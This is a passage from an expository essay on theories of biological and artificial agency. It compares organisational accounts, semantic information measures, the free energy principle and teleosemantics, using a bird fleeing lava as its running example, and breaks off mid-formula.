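Flames and whirlpools use up the differences in energy or matter that drive them. Terrence Deacon asked how anything could have emerged from such processes that works to preserve itself. His answer is the autogen, a hypothetical system much simpler than a cell, which García-Valdecasas describes and defends. It combines two processes, a set of chemical reactions and the formation of shells, and works as follows:

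1. The molecules of a set speed up one another's production. Left alone, this reaction would run until it had exhausted its raw materials.
2. A by-product of the reaction assembles itself into shells, as the proteins of a virus do.
3. Shells form most readily where the reaction is fastest, so they tend to enclose the molecules of the set. This cuts off the supply of raw materials and halts the reaction.
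4. If a shell breaks open where there are raw materials, the reaction starts again and produces a new shell. If the contents scatter, more than one can form.

In an autogen, two processes support each other and keep each other from running to exhaustion. The molecules can all change while this relation stays the same. García-Valdecasas argues that the integrity of this whole is the beneficiary that closure theories lack, and that an autogen therefore has purposes, while flames, tornadoes and sets of mutually catalysing molecules do not.

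The autogen shows how a system could repair itself without any parts for sensing or steering. But it is much less like the bird than this argument suggests. A closed autogen is inert and, like the rock, lasts because of its chemical bonds. It becomes active only after something has broken it, and it then does the same thing every time, so it repairs itself without being adaptive. A critic could also say that "beneficiary" is just a new name for whatever the processes preserve, in which case the autogen faces the same objection as closure.

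### Three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues try to state what all this requires of an agent. They complain that many definitions rely on words such as "action" and "perception", which need explaining just as much as "agent" does. For example, a widely used artificial intelligence textbook counts anything as an agent if it can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. Barandiaran and colleagues start from a plainer description: an agent is a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. From this they derive three conditions, and they argue that each is necessary for agency and that together they are sufficient.

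Individuality requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell stops this regress because it makes its own boundary.

**Interactional asymmetry** requires the system to be a source of activity. This is hard to define because physical interaction goes both ways, as when a bird and the air push on each other. Barandiaran and colleagues reject the idea that an agent must supply the energy, because a gliding bird gets much of its energy from the wind and is still doing something. Rosenblueth and colleagues had accepted the opposite conclusion about soaring birds. Statistics on the influence between a system and its environment do not settle the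 question either, because someone diving from a cliff and someone falling off it move in much the same way after the first split second.

Their solution is that an agent changes the conditions of the interaction. They write it as three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q

S is the agent's state and E is the environment's state. Q is the set of conditions that shape how they affect each other, and p is the part of Q that the agent can change. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. The third distinguishes them, because in it the agent's own state changes p during some interval T. The diver's leap ends the contact with the ground, and gravity then causes the fall. A bird that spreads its wings changes how the air acts on it, even if hot air from the lava then carries it up. The environment can change such conditions by accident,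 but an agent does so systematically and repeatedly.

**Normativity** requires that the changes be subject to a norm that comes from the system itself. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremors, but the tremors do not serve or follow any norm of theirs, and people do not call them actions. A system can fail to meet its own norm, as when a bacterium fails to find food, but a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.

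To count as an agent, a system must meet the asymmetry condition as well as the norm. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's temperature stays within its viable range, but the mother is the one who acts. Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium swimming towards food as an agent. Their conditions give the following results for the other cases.

| System | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
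|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in lava | No: it neither produces nor repairs itself | No: heat flows in and nothing in the rock regulates it | No | No |
| Candle flame | Doubtful: it keeps itself going but makes no boundary | No: it draws in air but cannot vary how it does so | Minimal at most: it can go out, but it does nothing to avoid this | No |
| Bacterium | Yes: it makes its own parts and membrane | Yes: it changes direction | Yes: its swimming serves its metabolism | Yes |
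| Fleeing bird | Yes: it grows and repairs its body | Yes: it takes off and steers | Yes: staying near the lava would kill it | Yes |
| Heat-avoiding robot | No: engineers assemble and repair it | Yes: it starts its motors and steers | No: the standard comes from the engineers | No |

The thermostat regulates the heater systematically, but it fails the conditions for the same reasons as the robot. The chance duplicate of the bird meets the conditions as soon as its body is working, because they concern its present organisation, not its ancestry. This is one of the clearest differences between this account and those that derive norms from natural selection.

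Barandiaran and colleagues define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and, by doing so, helps sustain itself. They do not restrict agency to living things. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) later traced a continuous path from self-maintaining protocells, simple forerunners of cells, to human autonomy.

### Goals in behaviour

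Much of what animals and people do has little to do with staying alive, so Barandiaran and Rama look for norms in behaviour itself. A habit maintains itself because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but a large web of interdependent habits has its own identity and conditions of survival, as a body does.

Within this web, they treat goals as temporary attractors, where an attractor is a state that a system tends towards from a range of starting points. They see that this cannot be the whole story. If every attractor were a goal, whatever happened in the end would count as success, and the main goal of every organism would be to die. They therefore require a certain structure from the beginning of an act to its end:

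- **Initiation:** the goal begins to shape the behaviour. Someone who finds a banknote in the street was not walking there in order to find it, but bends down in order to pick it up.
- **Modulation:** the agent compensates for disturbances or changes its strategy when something is in the way, as the bird does when it goes round the branch.
- **Termination:** after success, the agent moves on to something else. After failure, it tries again, adjusts its method, takes another route or gives up in favour of another goal.

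Termination is the main addition to the tests of plasticity and persistence. A robot that stops when it has finished a task may only have reached the end of its instructions, and a faulty washing machine that repeats its cycle forever is not trying to get the clothes clean. The requirement also helps with the bird surrounded by lava. It never escapes, but it tries one edge after another, and each failure changes what it does next. Barandiaran and Rama discuss a similar case, a migratory bird heading for a breeding ground ruined by climate change. The place still guides the bird's flight even though it can no longer breed there.

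Barandiaran and Rama test the scheme on a well-known mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it there several times. The adult then hides the toy at B while the infant watches, but after a few seconds' delay the infant still reaches for A. The error becomes more robust with more trials at A, and infants do significantly better if they are standing when they search at B. Barandiaran and Rama explain the error as a breakdown of coordination, in which the infant's practised reaching no longer serves the goal of getting the toy.

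This seems to describe well what goes wrong without appealing to evolution. Its link to self-maintenance is weaker, because reaching for the wrong place does not endanger the infant's body, and it is hard to see how it could endanger the infant's whole web of habits. Most of the explanation comes from the infant's goal of getting the toy.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) separate four properties that writers on agency often treat as one. Autonomy means that a system regenerates its own constraints. Goal-directedness means that it tends to stay viable. Agency further requires that it anticipate what may happen and adjust its interactions with the environment accordingly. Open-endedness means that it can change which futures are possible for it, for example by acquiring new senses or norms. They don't present these properties as successive stages.

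They object that accounts based on stable behaviour, such as that of Barandiaran and colleagues, are too permissive, since flames, hurricanes and thermostats also show it. The objection does not quite hold against the three conditions, which exclude flames and thermostats by requiring the system to have a norm of its own. But anticipation does add something, because a bird that leaves when it sees the glow acts before its body has warmed, while one that leaves only when its skin hurts is already responding to the heat. Di Paolo's adaptivity lies between the two, because it includes responding to where present tendencies lead.

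### Animals that die for something else

Suppose that the bird has eggs and stays on the nest as the lava approaches. Like the rock, it is destroyed where it sits. It may still shade the eggs, pant and shift its position, and it would have left if the nest had been empty. But if acting means contributing to one's own survival, staying on the nest is at best a failed act.

Many animals behave in ways that lead to their own death. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves its barbed sting in the skin and dies. Pacific salmon stop feeding, swim upstream, spawn and die. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) describes the males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, which mate so frantically that they become anaemic, bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season. Males that researchers kept from mating lived longer.

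One response is to count more than the individual organism as the system that maintains itself. According to García-Valdecasas, theorists of closure count an effect as a function if it helps to maintain the organism or contributes to its reproduction. A salmon that spawns then succeeds, because its lineage continues. But nothing in a salmon's body depends on spawning in the way that its heart depends on its gills, and a lineage has no membrane and doesn't direct its own movement. If reproduction counts because selection favoured it, the norm comes from a rival theory rather than from self-maintenance.

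The response works better for the bee. A colony feeds, defends and warms itself, so it is plausibly a self-maintaining system, and a worker's sting helps to preserve it. The worker would then be part of a larger agent. But the worker also feeds itself and finds its own way round obstacles, so the account would have to allow agents inside agents.

Another response distinguishes what makes something an agent from what each of its acts is for. The bird is an agent because it maintains itself, but its acts may also follow other norms. Barandiaran and colleagues allow this, saying that norms can depend only indirectly on vital needs, or belong to psychological and cultural forms of life that sustain themselves. A person who risks death for a cause fits that description. A bird that has returned to the same nest hundreds of times might fit it too, if tending the nest has become part of its web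 of habits. Pacific salmon do not fit it, because they spawn in only one season and so have no established habit of spawning to preserve.

Self-maintenance can therefore explain why the salmon is a system that acts, and why it avoids predators and rests during its journey, but not why it swims upstream.

### Goals that a designer set

A robot that rolls away from heat does so because engineers wanted it to. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) concludes that the apparent agency of machines reflects the agency of the people who made them. Jonas similarly argued that an organism has an identity of its own, while an artefact has only the identity people give it.

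The bird did not choose its goals either. It inherited its tendency to avoid heat from its ancestors. If a goal from outside could never be a system's own, the bird would have no more claim to its goals than the robot. The organisational account therefore needs a different test, and the obvious one is what happens when the system fails. Although a robot vacuum cleaner seems to look after itself by returning to its charger, it lasts as passively as a stone if its battery runs flat, and it works again once somebody charges it. A bird that runs out of energy dies and cannot be revived by feeding.

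Suppose engineers built a machine that made its own parts and would break down for good unless it avoided heat, and programmed it to do so. By the three conditions, avoiding heat would be the machine's own goal, even though the engineers had put it there. If they also programmed it to sort parcels, that goal would remain theirs, unless the machine obtained its materials by sorting parcels. Soto and Sonnenschein think machines are unlikely to reach even minimal agency, partly because organisms synthesise their own components and reproduce. This is a prediction, and the definition in *Defining Agency* leaves open the possibility of machine agency.

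### Whether agency explains anything

Rosslenbroich and colleagues (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, argue that biology wrongly excluded the agency of organisms for a long time. They draw on the historian Jessica Riskin, who described a conflict between people who attributed the activity of organisms to a divine engineer and people who reduced it to the mechanics of the organisms' parts. Neither side attributed the activity to the organism itself.

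DiFrisco and Gawne reply that agency is a concept without a research programme. They mainly criticize the view that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They think selection explains why organisms behave in ways that promote survival and reproduction, and feedback mechanisms explain how, so agency has nothing to explain except in humans and perhaps some other animals with complex brains. Quanta Magazine reports a similar complaint, that organismal agency is "just a gloss on something that science has always known".

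In support of this, they argue that saying an organism has the goal of healing does not help explain why a wound heals. Nobody can measure that goal separately from the healing, and knowing it does not help predict when healing will fail, whereas studying signalling molecules might. They add that no experiment can show that the organism "as a whole" caused something, because one cannot disturb the whole without disturbing its parts. They also doubt that choosing between behaviours distinguishes living things from nonliving ones. *E. coli* can switch from digesting glucose to digesting lactose, but the rolling patterns in a heated fluid also switch form when conditions change.

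Bickhard's distinction partly answers the example of the fluid. The bacterium's switch helps to keep it alive, whereas the fluid's new pattern does not preserve the fluid against anything. But DiFrisco and Gawne could accept this difference and explain the bacterium's switch by selection. They treat Moreno and Mossio separately from their main target. On their reading, theories of self-maintenance describe real processes in cells, and "agency" is a dispensable label for those processes.

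In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the paper contains a category error. For him, agency is a phenomenon that needs explaining, and it does not compete with mechanisms or selection. Melting can also be explained by the motion of molecules and the breaking of bonds, but nobody concludes that it is unreal or that physicists should stop using the word. Selection gave hares their ability to escape from foxes, just as it gave animals eyes, but a biologist who wants to understand vision still needs optics and neuroscience. Nobody can tell which way a particular hare will turn just from knowing that escaping is adaptive. The turn depends on how tired the hare is, where the fox is and what the ground is like, and Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how animals combine such factors.

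Ball agrees that some writers claim too much for agency and that its mechanisms are open to ordinary investigation, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. His reply shows that agency can be real even if mechanisms fully account for it, but not yet that it is a useful category. "Melting" is a useful category because very different substances melt and one general theory covers the change in all of them. Ball hopes for something similar for foxes chasing hares and phages, viruses that infect bacteria, pursuing their hosts. The phage is a poor example because phages cannot swim and reach bacteria largely by drifting. A white blood cell crawling after a bacterium would be a better example, but the two sides dispute whether such cases have enough in common with a fox for one theory to cover both.

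Talk of goals could be worth keeping even without such a theory. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and require less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. "The bird is getting away from the lava" is shorter than an account of its nerves. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, sets a higher standard for a scientific concept of agency, which must play a causal role and be indispensable to some explanations. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that the field has produced many suggestive descriptions and few experimental thresholds, and they propose a provisional set of measurable signs of agency. DiFrisco and Gawne would have reason to reconsider if biologists could use such signs to predict something about hares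 and white blood cells that they could not already predict from separate studies of each.

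## Information that a system needs in order to persist

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, suggest that a physical system is an agent to the extent that it has information about its surroundings that it needs to continue existing, and they propose a way to measure this information. A bird that cannot tell where lava is coming from will often fly the wrong way and die, whereas a rock melts whether or not anything about it reflects the lava's position.

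### Scrambling the correlations

In Claude Shannon's information theory, one thing carries information about another if the two are correlated. The usual measure is mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

The sum runs over all pairs of states, and it is zero if X and Y are independent. If the lava is equally likely to be to the east or the west, and the bird's brain reliably differs between the two cases, the brain carries one bit about the lava's position. But so does the rock, because its warmer side faces the lava. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call correlation of any kind syntactic information. Semantic information is the part of it that the system needs in order to persist, and they find it as follows:

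1. Choose a system, an environment, a period of time and the probabilities of their starting states.
2. Work out how viable the system is at the end of the period.
3. Return to the start and scramble the correlations. Each state of the system and each state of the environment stays as common as before, but the pairing between them is now random.
4. Work out the system's viability at the end again. The amount by which scrambling lowers it is the value of the information.

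The procedure needs a number for viability, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is high when a system could be in any of many states. Very few of the possible arrangements of an organism's atoms are alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that, for the bacterium *E. coli*, all possible arrangements outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2^46,000,000. A system with high entropy is therefore very unlikely to be alive.

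They give rocks, hurricanes and birds as examples. If someone swapped rocks between fields, about as many would crumble to dust within a year as before, so the value of information is very low for a rock. It is also low for a hurricane over an hour, because a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air would carry on much as before. But birds that remember where they hid food would be more likely to die within a year if they were moved to random surroundings, because their memories would no longer match the places around them.

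The measure therefore helps to exclude storms and flames, which self-maintenance alone did not exclude. A candle flame should score about as low as the hurricane, since it burns much the same way wherever there is air.

### A toy calculation

The numbers in this example are made up. Lava comes from the east or the west with equal probability, and the bird looks and flies the other way. A bird that flies away from the lava survives with probability 0.95, and one that flies towards it survives with probability 0.05. A living bird is in one of 2^10 equally likely states, and a dead one is in one of 2^20 others. If the bird survives with probability p, its entropy in bits is

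S = h(p) + 10p + 20(1 − p)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether it is alive.

- With the correlation intact, p is 0.95 and S is 0.29 + 9.5 + 1, or about 10.8 bits.
- With the correlation scrambled, the bird flies the right way half the time. Then p is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, and S is 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 bits.

The information therefore adds about 5.2 bits of viability. For the rock, the difference is zero, because lava from either side melts it and nothing the rock does depends on which side is warmer.

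The value can also be negative. A mutant bird that flew towards the glow would survive with probability 0.05 and end up with an entropy of 19.8 bits, so scrambling would improve its viability by 3.8 bits.

A heat-avoiding robot would score as well as the bird on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure if its working and wrecked states were as numerous as the bird's living and dead ones. The robot failed the organisational account because its norms came from engineers, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately ignore a system's origin, so the chance duplicate of the bird also scores as soon as it looks at the lava. A thermostat responds to room temperature too, but it lasts about as long whether its readings are right or wrong, so its information has almost no value for its own persistence.

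One bit of information can be worth several bits of viability because a system can use it to obtain far more energy than it takes to acquire the bit. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has time to visit only one of two places, one of which contains a hamburger with a million joules of usable energy. At room temperature, acquiring one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. Without the bit that specifies where the hamburger is, the system misses it half the time and loses half a million joules on average.

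### Which information matters, and when the system gets it

The value of information is different from its amount. A system might have 1,001 bits of information about its environment and need only the one that indicates where its food is. To measure the information that matters, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble as much of the correlation between system and environment as they can without changing the system's viability. They call the correlation that remains semantic information.

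In one simulated example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places and eats food on coming within one place of it. The food is equally likely to be in any of the five places, and the agent has exact information about its location, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can reach food in any of the three middle places immediately, so it only has to distinguish "far left", "near" and "far right", which have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. That takes about 1.37 bits. Scrambling all the information lowers the agent's viability by 22.1 bits, in a model where death adds 100 bits of entropy. For an agent that moves away from food, the same 1.37 bits have a value of −13.7 bits.

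Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, apply the theory to a simulated forager on a plane. The forager burns fuel at a constant rate, moves in a straight line and turns only when its sensor detects food. Sowinski and colleagues use its expected lifetime as the measure of viability, and scramble its information by adding noise to the sensor. A noise level η spreads the forager's heading evenly over 180η degrees on either side of the food, and the information per detection is

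log₂(1/η) bits

At η = 1/16, the heading is off by at most about 11 degrees and the sensor supplies 4 bits. At η = 1/4, the heading can be off by up to 45 degrees and the sensor supplies 2 bits. The simulation ran 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels. Up to a critical level, noise made little or no difference to how long the forager lived. Above that level, lifetimes fell sharply. Small errors are harmless because a forager whose heading is off by an angle θ passes food at a distance d with a gap of d·sin θ, and it still collects the food if the gap is small enough. A bird fleeing lava probably has even more room for error, since most directions away from a flow are good enough.

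The food-caching bird's information is what Kolchinsky and Wolpert call stored semantic information, because the bird already has it when the period begins. A bacterium that keeps sampling the water for sugar acquires its information during the period, and they call this observed semantic information. They measure it with transfer entropy, which is how much the environment's present state reduces uncertainty about the system's next state when the system's present state is already known. To scramble it, they leave the starting states alone and change how the system responds to its environment. The information the bird gets by looking up and seeing the lava is observed, but it counts as stored if the period starts just after the bird looks.

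The distinction matters because passive things can have stored information. Suppose that a cook keeps blocks of ice in a freezer and blocks of salt in a cupboard. A block's material then carries one bit of information about its location. If someone shuffled the blocks, half of the ice would end up in the cupboard and melt, so the information has positive value by the definition, even though the cook did all the sorting. The blocks have no observed information, because a block's material already determines its location and the surroundings add nothing new. A test for agency based on the theory should therefore rely mainly on observed information, though this would leave out the remembered food caches.

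### The free energy principle

Kolchinsky and Wolpert begin with a system and ask what information it needs. The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, begins with the question of what must be true of anything that exists as a distinct thing. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, divide the world into four groups of variables. For the bird, one could take the internal states μ to be those of its brain, the sensory states s those of its eyes and skin, the active states a those of its muscles, and the external states η everything outside. The groups influence one another according to four equations:

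dη/dt = f₁(η, s, a) + noise

ds/dt = f₂(η, s, a) + noise

da/dt = f₃(s, a, μ) + noise

dμ/dt = f₄(s, a, μ) + noise

The internal and external states influence each other only through the sensory and active states, which together form a Markov blanket. Neither appears in the equation for the other. Someone who knew the blanket's full history could learn nothing more about the lava by examining the brain.

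The brain and the lava are still correlated, because both interact with the blanket. For every history of the blanket, there is a most likely history of the internal states and a probability distribution over what happened outside. If different blanket histories always go with different internal histories, one can work out the distribution from the internal states, as though they encoded a belief about the outside. Because nobody can observe the internal states through the blanket, Friston and colleagues claim only that these states look as if they are inferring the external ones.

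The principle takes its name from a quantity that combines two kinds of mismatch. In the notation of Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, slightly simplified, it is

F = −log P(o) + KL[Q(w) ‖ P(w|o)]

where o is what the system senses, w is the hidden state of the world and Q is the system's belief about w. The first term, surprisal, is large when the sensation is improbable for a system of this kind. The second measures how far the belief is from the one that correct reasoning would give.

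Another invented example shows how a system can reduce both terms. Suppose that lava is near 10 per cent of the time, and that the bird feels heat with probability 0.9 when lava is near and 0.1 when it isn't. The overall probability of feeling heat is then 0.18, which gives a surprisal of about 2.5 bits. A bird that feels heat should conclude that the chance of lava is 50 per cent. If its belief is still at 10 per cent, the second term adds 0.5 bits, for a total free energy of 3.0 bits. Updating the belief brings the total down to 2.5. If the bird then flies somewhere cooler and updates its belief again, the total falls to 0.3 bits, because not feeling heat has a probability of 0.82. Friston and others use the term active inference for reducing free energy by acting as well as by updating beliefs.

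This describes the escape but may not explain it. According to *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), the principle picks out the least surprising path that the system can take. Low surprisal means doing what is typical for that kind of system, and a rock that lies still is also doing what rocks typically do.

### Stones, tea and planning

Friston and colleagues know that the principle applies very widely, and they distinguish several kinds of "particle", their word for anything with internal states and a blanket. An inert particle has no active states, so its internal states cannot be detected from outside. Their example is the interior of a black hole. They restrict claims about inference to active particles, and say that this rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind.

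This restriction probably does not exclude the rock. A stone can be divided into a core and two shells. According to the heat equation, each layer's temperature depends directly only on adjacent layers. If the outer shell is sensory, the inner shell is active and the core is internal, the four equations seem to hold, because the inner shell responds directly to the core and the outer shell but not to the lava. Heat from the core also eventually affects the surroundings. On a literal reading of the definition, the stone then has active states.

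Beni and Friston offer a better criterion, the temporal depth of a system's generative model. A generative model gives the probabilities with which hidden causes produce sensations, and it has temporal depth if it covers the future consequences of the system's possible actions. They discuss a cup of tea cooling in a cold room. The tea's rate of cooling depends only on the present difference in temperature, so we need not credit it with expectations, even though it can be described as approaching a goal by negative feedback. The same is true of a stone warming up in lava.

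They contrast the tea with the person drinking it, who adds cold milk because she expects it to make the tea drinkable, and may take a small sip first to find out how hot it is. Systems of this kind look as if they minimise expected free energy:

expected free energy = expected cost − expected information gain

The cost here is the surprisal of the sensations that an action would bring, such as a scalded tongue, and the sip is worthwhile because of the information it provides. A bird that circled above the lava to see which way it was flowing would also fit the description. Friston and colleagues add that in what they call strange particles, actions affect the internal states only through their effects on the senses. Such a system has to infer its own actions, which makes it appear to have agency.

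Temporal depth is a much stricter criterion for agency than the organisational account's. Beni and Friston say that a single cell, like natural selection, may have a layered structure and still lack advanced agency, though they do not deny that both have simpler forms of goal-directedness. Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, counted a bacterium swimming towards food as an agent without requiring it to plan.

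If the bird flies from every glow, its behaviour doesn't show which model it has, because a simple rule linking glow to flight predicts that behaviour just as well as a model of future consequences does. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary the consequences, for instance by blocking an exit the bird has used before, and see whether it changes its route before reaching the obstacle.

### Whose boundary is it?

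A similar doubt applies to the blanket itself. The term comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on networks of variables, where the Markov blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In a simple model where the eye affects the brain and the brain affects the wing muscles, the blanket of the brain is the eye and the muscles. If the modeller adds air temperature as another influence on the muscles, air temperature becomes part of the blanket too. But the bird has not changed, and nobody would call air temperature part of its boundary.

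In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) argue that the literature on the free energy principle conflates two uses of Markov blankets. Pearl's blankets are tools for reasoning with a model, while Friston's are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and its environment. The mathematics of Pearl's blankets does not establish that such boundaries exist, so anyone who wants to use blankets to show where organisms end needs to make and defend further assumptions.

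One reply is that a model can be useful without being literally true. Beni and Friston cite Kirchhoff and colleagues for the point that such models can be scientifically credible without representing every aspect of a system literally. But Beni and Friston also say that the models contain idealisations and distortions, and that one cannot draw direct conclusions from them about the nature and scope of agency. If so, the models cannot directly show whether the bird or the rock is an agent. Friston and colleagues give a different reason for starting from blankets. They argue that, given only a probabilistic description of a system, independence between variables is the only way to separate the system from everything else. That may be true, but a description with different variables could still yield a different boundary.

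Boundaries also have to last over time. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) looks for agents in simple artificial universes, including the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. Methods that identify patterns separately at each moment cannot establish which glider is which after two collide, and Biehl finds the same problem in an earlier version of Friston's blankets. The fleeing bird poses a milder version of this problem, because it exchanges air and water with its surroundings throughout.

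Biehl's solution is to look for patterns that extend over time as well as space, in which every part makes every other part more probable. For two parts a and b, this means that

log₂ [p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))] > 0

A larger pattern passes the test only if the corresponding quantity is positive for every way of dividing the pattern into parts. Half a bird makes the other half much more likely, and a bird now makes a bird a second later more likely. Soap bubbles also pass, and rocks presumably do too. Biehl accepts that many such entities are not agents and adds separate definitions of action and perception. Checking every possible division is infeasible for large systems without considerable approximation.

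### What the analyst chooses

The value of information depends on the period considered as well as the boundary. In the toy case it is zero after a millisecond, because the lava has not yet killed any bird, and zero after a century, because every bird is dead with or without the information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the relevant periods for humans run from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years.

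The value of the information depends just as much on the starting probabilities. If the lava always came from the east, the bird's senses would have no uncertainty to reduce. Scrambling would change nothing, so the value would be zero, even though the bird looked and flew west exactly as before.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose making these choices less arbitrary by searching for the boundaries, periods and starting probabilities that give the most semantic information. An analyst could then find agents without deciding beforehand where to look. They leave open which of their quantities to maximise. The choice could matter, because the food-seeking agent and the one that moves away from food have the same amount of semantic information, but the value of that information is positive for one and negative for the other.

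Negative entropy is also a questionable measure of viability. Suppose the lava hardens around a dead bird and holds it so rigidly that it has only 2^5 possible states. The bird that sees the lava then ends up with an entropy of 10.0 bits and the scrambled bird with 8.5. Seeing the lava therefore has a value of −1.5 bits, although it still raises the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.95. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy and little chance of being in a viable state. Using the probability of survival instead would avoid this problem, but the analyst would have to specify which states count as alive, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider extremely difficult even for *E. coli*.

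They criticise older theories of meaningful information for relying on goals that an outside scientist assigns, but admit that the scientist also chooses the viability function. They defend this choice by arguing that such a function applies to any physical system, and that a system has to exist to pursue almost any goal. Sowinski and colleagues go further, calling viability endogenous, or coming from the system itself. In their model, the forager's lifetime does follow from its dynamics, but they decided that running out of fuel counts as death. It helps that they got similar results with other viability functions and ways of searching for food.

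The bird that stays on its eggs as the lava approaches is a harder case. Its information about where the eggs are keeps it in danger, and if that information were scrambled, the bird would be more likely to wander off and live. The information therefore has a negative value on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, which they describe as a sign of pathological behaviour, as when a bacterium senses food and swims away from it. An analyst could get a positive value by also counting the chicks' survival, but the bird's own persistence gives no reason to count it.

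## Functions and representations that come from selection

Correlation alone does not make an inner state a representation, because a stone's temperature correlates with lava better than a bird's alarm does, yet only the bird can be mistaken. A stone at 900 °C has been heated by something at least that hot, whereas a bird may take off in alarm at a sheet of orange plastic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a problem with the simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. Since paper caused the state, the theory implies that the state represents cats or crumpled paper, so the person made no mistake. Likewise, the bird's alarm would represent fire or orange plastic or anything else that ever set it off. Philosophers call this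 the disjunction problem, after the "or". The problem also arises when no one is mistaken. If a friend's talk about a childhood dog reminds you of a cat you once had, the talk causes your thought, but you are not thinking about the talk.

A state can be mistaken only if it can fail to meet a norm. According to teleosemantics, this norm comes from functions, and most of its defenders think functions come from selection. The alarm is supposed to occur when there is danger, in roughly the sense in which a heart is supposed to pump, so an alarm set off by plastic is a mistake. The stone's temperature can't be mistaken in this way, because the stone isn't supposed to be at any particular temperature.

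### Functions as selected effects

In the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it results in Z. Hearts, for example, are there because they pump blood. But suppose a man grips a live pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through, and the current keeps his grip in place. By this definition, the function of his grip would be to let electricity run through him, an objection Wright later conceded. The definition also makes it unclear how a heart that cannot pump could have the function of pumping.

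The selected effects theory requires a history of selection instead. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) defends a version of it, using zebra stripes as one example. Biting flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, so striped zebras out-reproduced stripeless ones, which partly explains why zebras have stripes today. The function of the stripes is therefore to deter flies. Because history determines a trait's function, a trait can have a function that its present condition prevents it from performing. A broken wing still has the function of flight because earlier wings were selected for enabling flight.

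Defenders of the theory use "supposed to" in a weak sense. It implies that a trait can malfunction, but not that anyone ought to do or want anything. For example, a virus has proteins whose function is to get it into human cells, but that doesn't mean anyone should want them to succeed.

Selection also sets a standard of success for behaviour that self-maintenance could not explain. Salmon that swam upstream left more offspring than salmon that stayed in the sea, so swimming upstream can have a function even though the salmon die. A bird that stays on its eggs may be doing what selection favoured, if enough of its ancestors saved their eggs this way. In that case, staying has the function of protecting the eggs, and it would fail to perform that function against lava.

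Ruth Millikan gave one of the most detailed versions of the theory in 1984. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, sets out her definition, which for the bird's alarm circuit comes to four conditions:

1. The circuit belongs to a family held together by copying. One thing is a copy of another if it resembles it because of it, and would have been different if the original had been different. Genes are copies in this sense. Arms are not, because two parents who had each lost the left arm in childhood would still have a child with two arms. Organs and circuits qualify indirectly, since copied genes have the function of building them.
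2. Some earlier circuits in the family got their owners away from harmful heat.
3. Circuits with this structure did so more often than the alternatives, and did so because of their structure.
4. This difference helps to explain why the circuit exists today.

The water cycle fails the first condition because each round causes the next but isn't copied by it. The Earth's orbit passes the test for copying, since if the Earth's position and velocity had been different last year, they would be different this year too. But selection between orbits doesn't explain why the Earth is where it is.

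Traits can also lose their functions. Selection once favoured flight in the ancestors of emus, but an emu's small wings no longer have that function. Some defenders therefore count only recent selection when assigning functions.

### Four accounts of the bird's alarm

Presumably few of the bird's ancestors encountered lava, so selection is unlikely to have produced a state that represents lava specifically. The state more likely represents fire, heat or glowing surfaces, and teleosemanticists disagree about how to choose between these.

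Fred Dretske began with indication. A state R indicates a condition C if

P(C | R) = 1

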